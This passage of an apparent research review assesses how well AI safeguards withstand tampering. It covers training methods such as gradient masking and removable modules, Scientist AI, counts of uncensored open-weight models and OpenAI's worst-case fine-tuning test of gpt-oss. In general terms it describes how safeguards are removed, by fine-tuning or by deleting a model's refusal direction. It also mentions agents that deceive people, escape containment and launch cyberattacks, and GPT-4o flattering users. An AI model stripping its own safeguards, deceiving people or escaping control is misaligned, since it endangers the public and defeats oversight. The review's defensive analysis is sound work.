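| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking resisted tampering seven times as long as unlearning and exactly as long as strict filtering, so its advantage over filtering is that it copes better with bad labels. The full training set contained roughly 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the model had missed. The sevenfold advantage over unlearning may not hold elsewhere, since Rathi and Radford found a much smaller gap between document filtering and RMU, an unlearning method, in a larger model.

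All these results measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for useful tests of dangerous ability, and Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data. Their proposal comes closest in this section to the argument from fragile safeguards. They write that determined attackers still get past refusal training and output filters, and that this "motivates interventions earlier in the training pipeline". But their method, like filtering, targets what a model knows rather than whether it refuses.

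### Removable modules

A company may want to give virology help to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each group of users. Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM, to replace these separate models with one training run. The model has a main network that is always active and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the main network. The company can then switch modules on or off for different users.

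The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With complete labels, an 800-million-parameter model with its modules removed performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. With half the labels missing, it retained less ability in the removed subjects than filtered models did. Its performance on them matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of training, compared with 85% for filtering. Brief fine-tuning restored most of the ability that an unlearning method had suppressed, but much less of what GRAM had removed.

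A simpler approach did nearly as well when the labels were complete. The researchers pretrained a model without the sensitive subjects and later added each subject as a separate set of LoRA weights. The model became less accurate when they combined several sets, and the approach handled missing labels no better than filtering did. Still, the result suggests that durability depends mostly on keeping sensitive knowledge out of the shared weights, and that a model can learn this knowledge late if it stays separate.

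Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules, because anyone with the whole model could switch them back on. Restrictions that leave the knowledge in the model have a similar weakness. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) mentions one design that trains a model to use certain knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password. Someone who can alter the weights might remove this restriction much as they would remove the model's tendency to refuse.

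Roland and colleagues note that refusal training "leave[s] the underlying capability intact", but their main aim is to control who can use which abilities. They also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. This is a serious gap because every assistant goes through post-training.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be trained to explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, to help build more advanced AI safely, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

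It addresses the problem of agency, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scientist AI* as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to limit the goals and the means while making the system as intelligent as possible. The 2025 proposal is based mainly on the danger that capable agents will deceive people, protect themselves and escape human control. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio likewise discusses agents that escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. Neither argument depends on refusals being easy to remove.

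Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It differs from ordinary training in two main ways, the first of which is how the training data represents claims. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the data records that the engineer made this claim, and the system treats whether the bridge is safe as a separate question. The aim is for the system to explain what people write without learning to imitate them.

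Scientist AI also differs in that its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A published election forecast can change how people vote, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to influence elections. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still predict the effects of its own answers, and separate code would withhold any answer predicted to increase risk too much.

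The paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would add more than an accepted amount of risk even with the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

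The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are really small. Bengio and his co-workers argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

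0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper notes that the theorem does not assume errors are independent. That would be a poor assumption, because errors across thousands of messages can have one cause, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The paper responds that nothing in training encourages a predictor to develop a harmful cause of this kind. This is plausible, but it is an argument about C, and nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim by training many predictors and finding too many dangerous ones, but failing to find them would not prove it.

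No one has yet published an experiment on a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the system that would process the data but does not provide the system. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, announced the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero has published an experiment on whether language models detect changes to their activations, but it used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

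Tampering falls outside the theorem, which covers only the developer's own training run. Someone who fine-tuned the predictor to pursue a goal would be starting a new run that breaks the theorem's conditions, and someone who downloaded it could leave out the guardrail code. The paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and hostile prompts. The design is also in tension with filtering, because a predictor that judges whether an action could help someone make a weapon probably needs some of the knowledge that filtering removes. The design therefore suits a system kept on a company's own servers better than an open-weight release.

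### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that would provide a quantitative safety guarantee instead of relying on testing alone. Each needs a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

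Take a warehouse robot that must never touch a person while moving. Suppose it starts a one-second movement only if the nearest person is more than 3 metres away, and travels at most 1 metre. The world model assumes that people move at most 1.5 metres in that time. The smallest possible remaining gap is then

3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 metres

so a verifier can prove that the rule is safe. If someone runs 3 metres towards the robot, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer describes the warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for world models that overestimate possible dangers where feasible. The model does not have to describe the whole world, only what matters for the specification.

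Doing this is much harder for a chatbot that must never help anyone build a weapon. The specification would have to define what counts as help, and the world model would have to cover what people might do with an answer. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates.

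Guaranteed Safe AI could apply to propensity or agency, depending on the specification, but it does not by itself remove knowledge. It aims for reliable AI in general, and its definition does not depend on any weakness in refusal training. Some parts have experimental support. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learned world models with measurable error and on agents that improve with safety guarantees. But the paper describes a combined system, in which an agent learns a world model and verifies its behaviour as it goes, as a vision for future research.

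No published work has tested such a guarantee against the attacks that remove refusals from language models. A proof about one set of weights would not apply to an altered set, so an attacker who could fine-tune the model could bypass the proof. A guarantee could survive if the verifier checked every action from outside the model, but then it would protect people only where someone kept the verifier running.

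## What released models and developers' practice show

How much shallow refusal matters in practice depends mostly on who can change a model's weights. Anyone can change an open-weight model, and people have published thousands of altered versions. When deciding whether to release its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and tested what the larger model could do without them. Few other developers of open-weight models report such tests, and most write little about safety in pretraining.

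### Who can tamper with a model

| Type of access | Who can change the weights | Who controls outside filters | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | The user | No |
| Fine-tuning sold as a service | Customers, through the data they upload | The company | Yes |
| Closed weights | Only the company | The company | Yes |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filters that came with it. The developer cannot recall the model, either. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model is open-weight and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Refusal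 training in an open-weight model therefore protects mainly against people who use the model without modifying it.

A company that sells fine-tuning has more control because it can screen the data that customers upload, test the resulting model and keep its own filters running. Screening is imperfect, though, because there is still no reliable way to detect disguised harmful data.

When a model's weights are closed, outsiders can only prompt it, unless they steal the weights. Shallow refusal is still a weakness, because a clever prompt can get the model past the first few words of its answer, where it would normally refuse. But the company can block the answer with a filter, watch for repeated misuse and close accounts.

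### The safety gap

Developers usually test a model with its refusals in place, which reveals little about what an attacker could get from it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure the difference. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. For each model they calculated

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions

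The safety gap is this value without safeguards minus the value with them. For biology, the researchers measured the first factor with 283 open-ended dangerous questions and the second with the WMDP multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning or by removing the refusal direction, but used only fine-tuning on the largest model.

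The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy on the biology questions. Larger models were more accurate, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, so the safety gap also widened with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

A wider gap does not mean that larger models lose their refusals more easily. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 4% to 90% in both a small model with 55% accuracy and a large one with 85%. The gaps are

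small model: (0.90 − 0.04) × 0.55 ≈ 0.47

large model: (0.90 − 0.04) × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

The large model has the wider gap only because it contains more knowledge. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of pretraining would lower the accuracy, and more durable refusals would limit the rise in compliance.

The measure is rough, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies compliance on one set of questions by accuracy on another, and a model may be worse at giving dangerous instructions than at picking the right answer from a list. It also gives credit for guessing, so a model that complied with everything and guessed every answer would score 0.25. Multiple-choice accuracy also misses some of the damage from tampering. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, although removing the refusal direction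 had little effect.

The tests covered only two model families, both with ordinary safety training, but they show why a developer can't judge the risk of an open-weight release from refusal rates. With safeguards on, the larger models looked about as safe as the smaller ones, despite having much more knowledge that an attacker could use.

### Altered models in circulation

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most recent count. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The copies are easier to run on ordinary computers. They also keep a model available if a hosting site deletes the original, because they are spread across other accounts and sites.

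The average number of new altered models per month rose from about 89 to about 338 after software that automated their production appeared in November 2025. At least 1,055 accounts have made altered models, and 61% of those accounts published only one.

Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. A hosting site could therefore slow their spread by acting against a few accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from the main site along with its models, but that doesn't affect copies on people's own computers.

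10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend altered models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses, and the largest group was general chatbots. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the surge in altered models. Application makers seem to respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models are available.

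Other researchers have reached different totals by counting different things. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) covered 8,608 repositories (pages from which people can download a model) and found that more than half of the models came in a format suited to consumer hardware. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. They report that 25 of these had over a million downloads each. But they included base models that never had safety training, one of which has the most downloads, over 19 million, so their total isn't the number of models from which someone removed refusals. The 10a Labs count is a better measure of that, although 10a Labs also counted repositories, some of which may hold the same weights, and relied on GPT-5 to classify them.

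These figures don't measure how much harm the models have done. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that developers cannot see what people ask a model running on their own computers, so the evidence on use is largely anecdotal. The counts do establish that removing refusals is now routine outside research laboratories, but not whether earlier safety training would have made removal harder.

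### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company could not then revoke access. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

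The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while preserving its general ability. They then trained two versions to do as well as possible, one in biology with access to web browsing and the other in cybersecurity. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

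The question was whether either version would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

The extra training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss before the extra training.

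The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had not refused any of the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed at tasks for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. The original model, the altered model and o3 were all unable to complete a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models had not reached the High level. That conclusion and their small advantage over existing open-weight models contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. The case for release therefore depended on what the model could do without refusals, and more durable refusals would not have changed the worst case that OpenAI tested.

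The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training and so probably overstated its advantage. But they also point out that if each new model is compared only with those already available, a series of releases could each add a little risk and eventually reach a dangerous level. They therefore say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

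The test also did not include further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The researchers say this might have made the model more capable. The study therefore does not show how well the filter would withstand an attacker who had those documents.

Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One reviewer, the independent AI evaluation organization METR (2025), says that its review was intentionally narrow and took place under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. The findings also reflect the attack methods and rival models of mid-2025. OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights, so future attackers can apply better methods to them.

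### What developers report about earlier training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training a model to resist it. Six described some selection or filtering of data for safety.

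| Description of safety-related data work | Model families |
|---|---|
| A separate section | IBM's Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| None | DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE Deep, LLaDA 8B, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 |

Fewer than six out of ten developers described safety measures in pretraining itself, since some of the descriptions counted concern data for midtraining or post-training. But a developer may filter pretraining data without mentioning it. The survey measured only how much developers wrote about their safety measures, not how well those measures worked.

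Short descriptions of data filtering can also leave out important differences. For example, in the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI mentions filtering out hazardous knowledge about biology, which would describe both its own partial cuts and the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know how much text the developer removed and how much the filter missed.

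Developers have adopted some early safety measures, but the ones they have publicly described mostly involve removing training data. Anthropic's 2026 system card, for example, mentions filtering. Filtering targets what a model knows rather than whether it refuses. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are among the model families that people alter most often, even though both companies mention selecting data for safety.

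### JT-Safe-V2, a model described as safe by design

In *JT-Safe-V2*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a 35-billion-parameter model that China Mobile trained with safety as a goal at every stage. They argue that many failures begin with pretraining data that is wrong, contradictory or missing context.

Their first measure before post-training is to put notes in front of documents on details such as the source, date, subject and credibility. For example, if an article says only that "the president" announced a policy "yesterday", a note could identify the country and year. Other notes describe the reasoning in the text or its intended purpose. The model reads the notes but is not trained to predict them.

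The second measure changes how the developers run pretraining. Updates to a model normally get smaller towards the end of training, but Feng and colleagues keep their size constant, save versions of the model at intervals and average the weights of several of them. They do this to make training more stable and to stop the model from forgetting earlier material. Neither measure directly teaches the model to refuse.

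Most of the training aimed at harmful requests happens in post-training. The model first learns from selected example answers, including some that follow instructions to put safety first. Reinforcement learning then penalizes answers that break safety rules and rewards accuracy and helpfulness.

The finished JT-Safe-V2 model does well on ordinary safety tests. Among five models compared on 21 tests, it had the highest score on ten and tied for the highest on two. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, it scored 99.8, compared with 99.0 for Qwen3.5-35B, a model of the same size. Qwen3.5-35B did slightly better on Jbdistill, another test of hostile prompts, with 97.1 against 96.2. JT-Safe-V2's clearest lead was on a Chinese test of safety knowledge, where it scored 97.8 and the next best model scored 88.7.

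These scores cannot show that the early measures caused the difference, because the five models also differed in their data and post-training. Feng and colleagues tested the notes separately, but only for their effect on knowledge and truthfulness. When they continued pretraining from an already well-trained version, adding notes improved scores on three general knowledge exams. Including notes in fine-tuning raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, from 81.5% to 86.5%. The notes did not consistently help other models, and the largest Qwen model tested lost about 2 points on one of the exams.

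The results suggest that the notes can make this model more accurate, but do not show that they make it refuse more reliably. Feng and colleagues say that developers can add the notes at any stage without retraining from scratch, so their experiments give little reason to start adding them at the beginning of pretraining.

JT-Safe-V2's developers released its weights but did not report whether it still refuses after fine-tuning or after someone removes its refusal direction. Until someone runs those tests, "safe by design" describes how they trained the model, and there is no evidence that this training makes its safeguards harder to remove than an ordinary model's.
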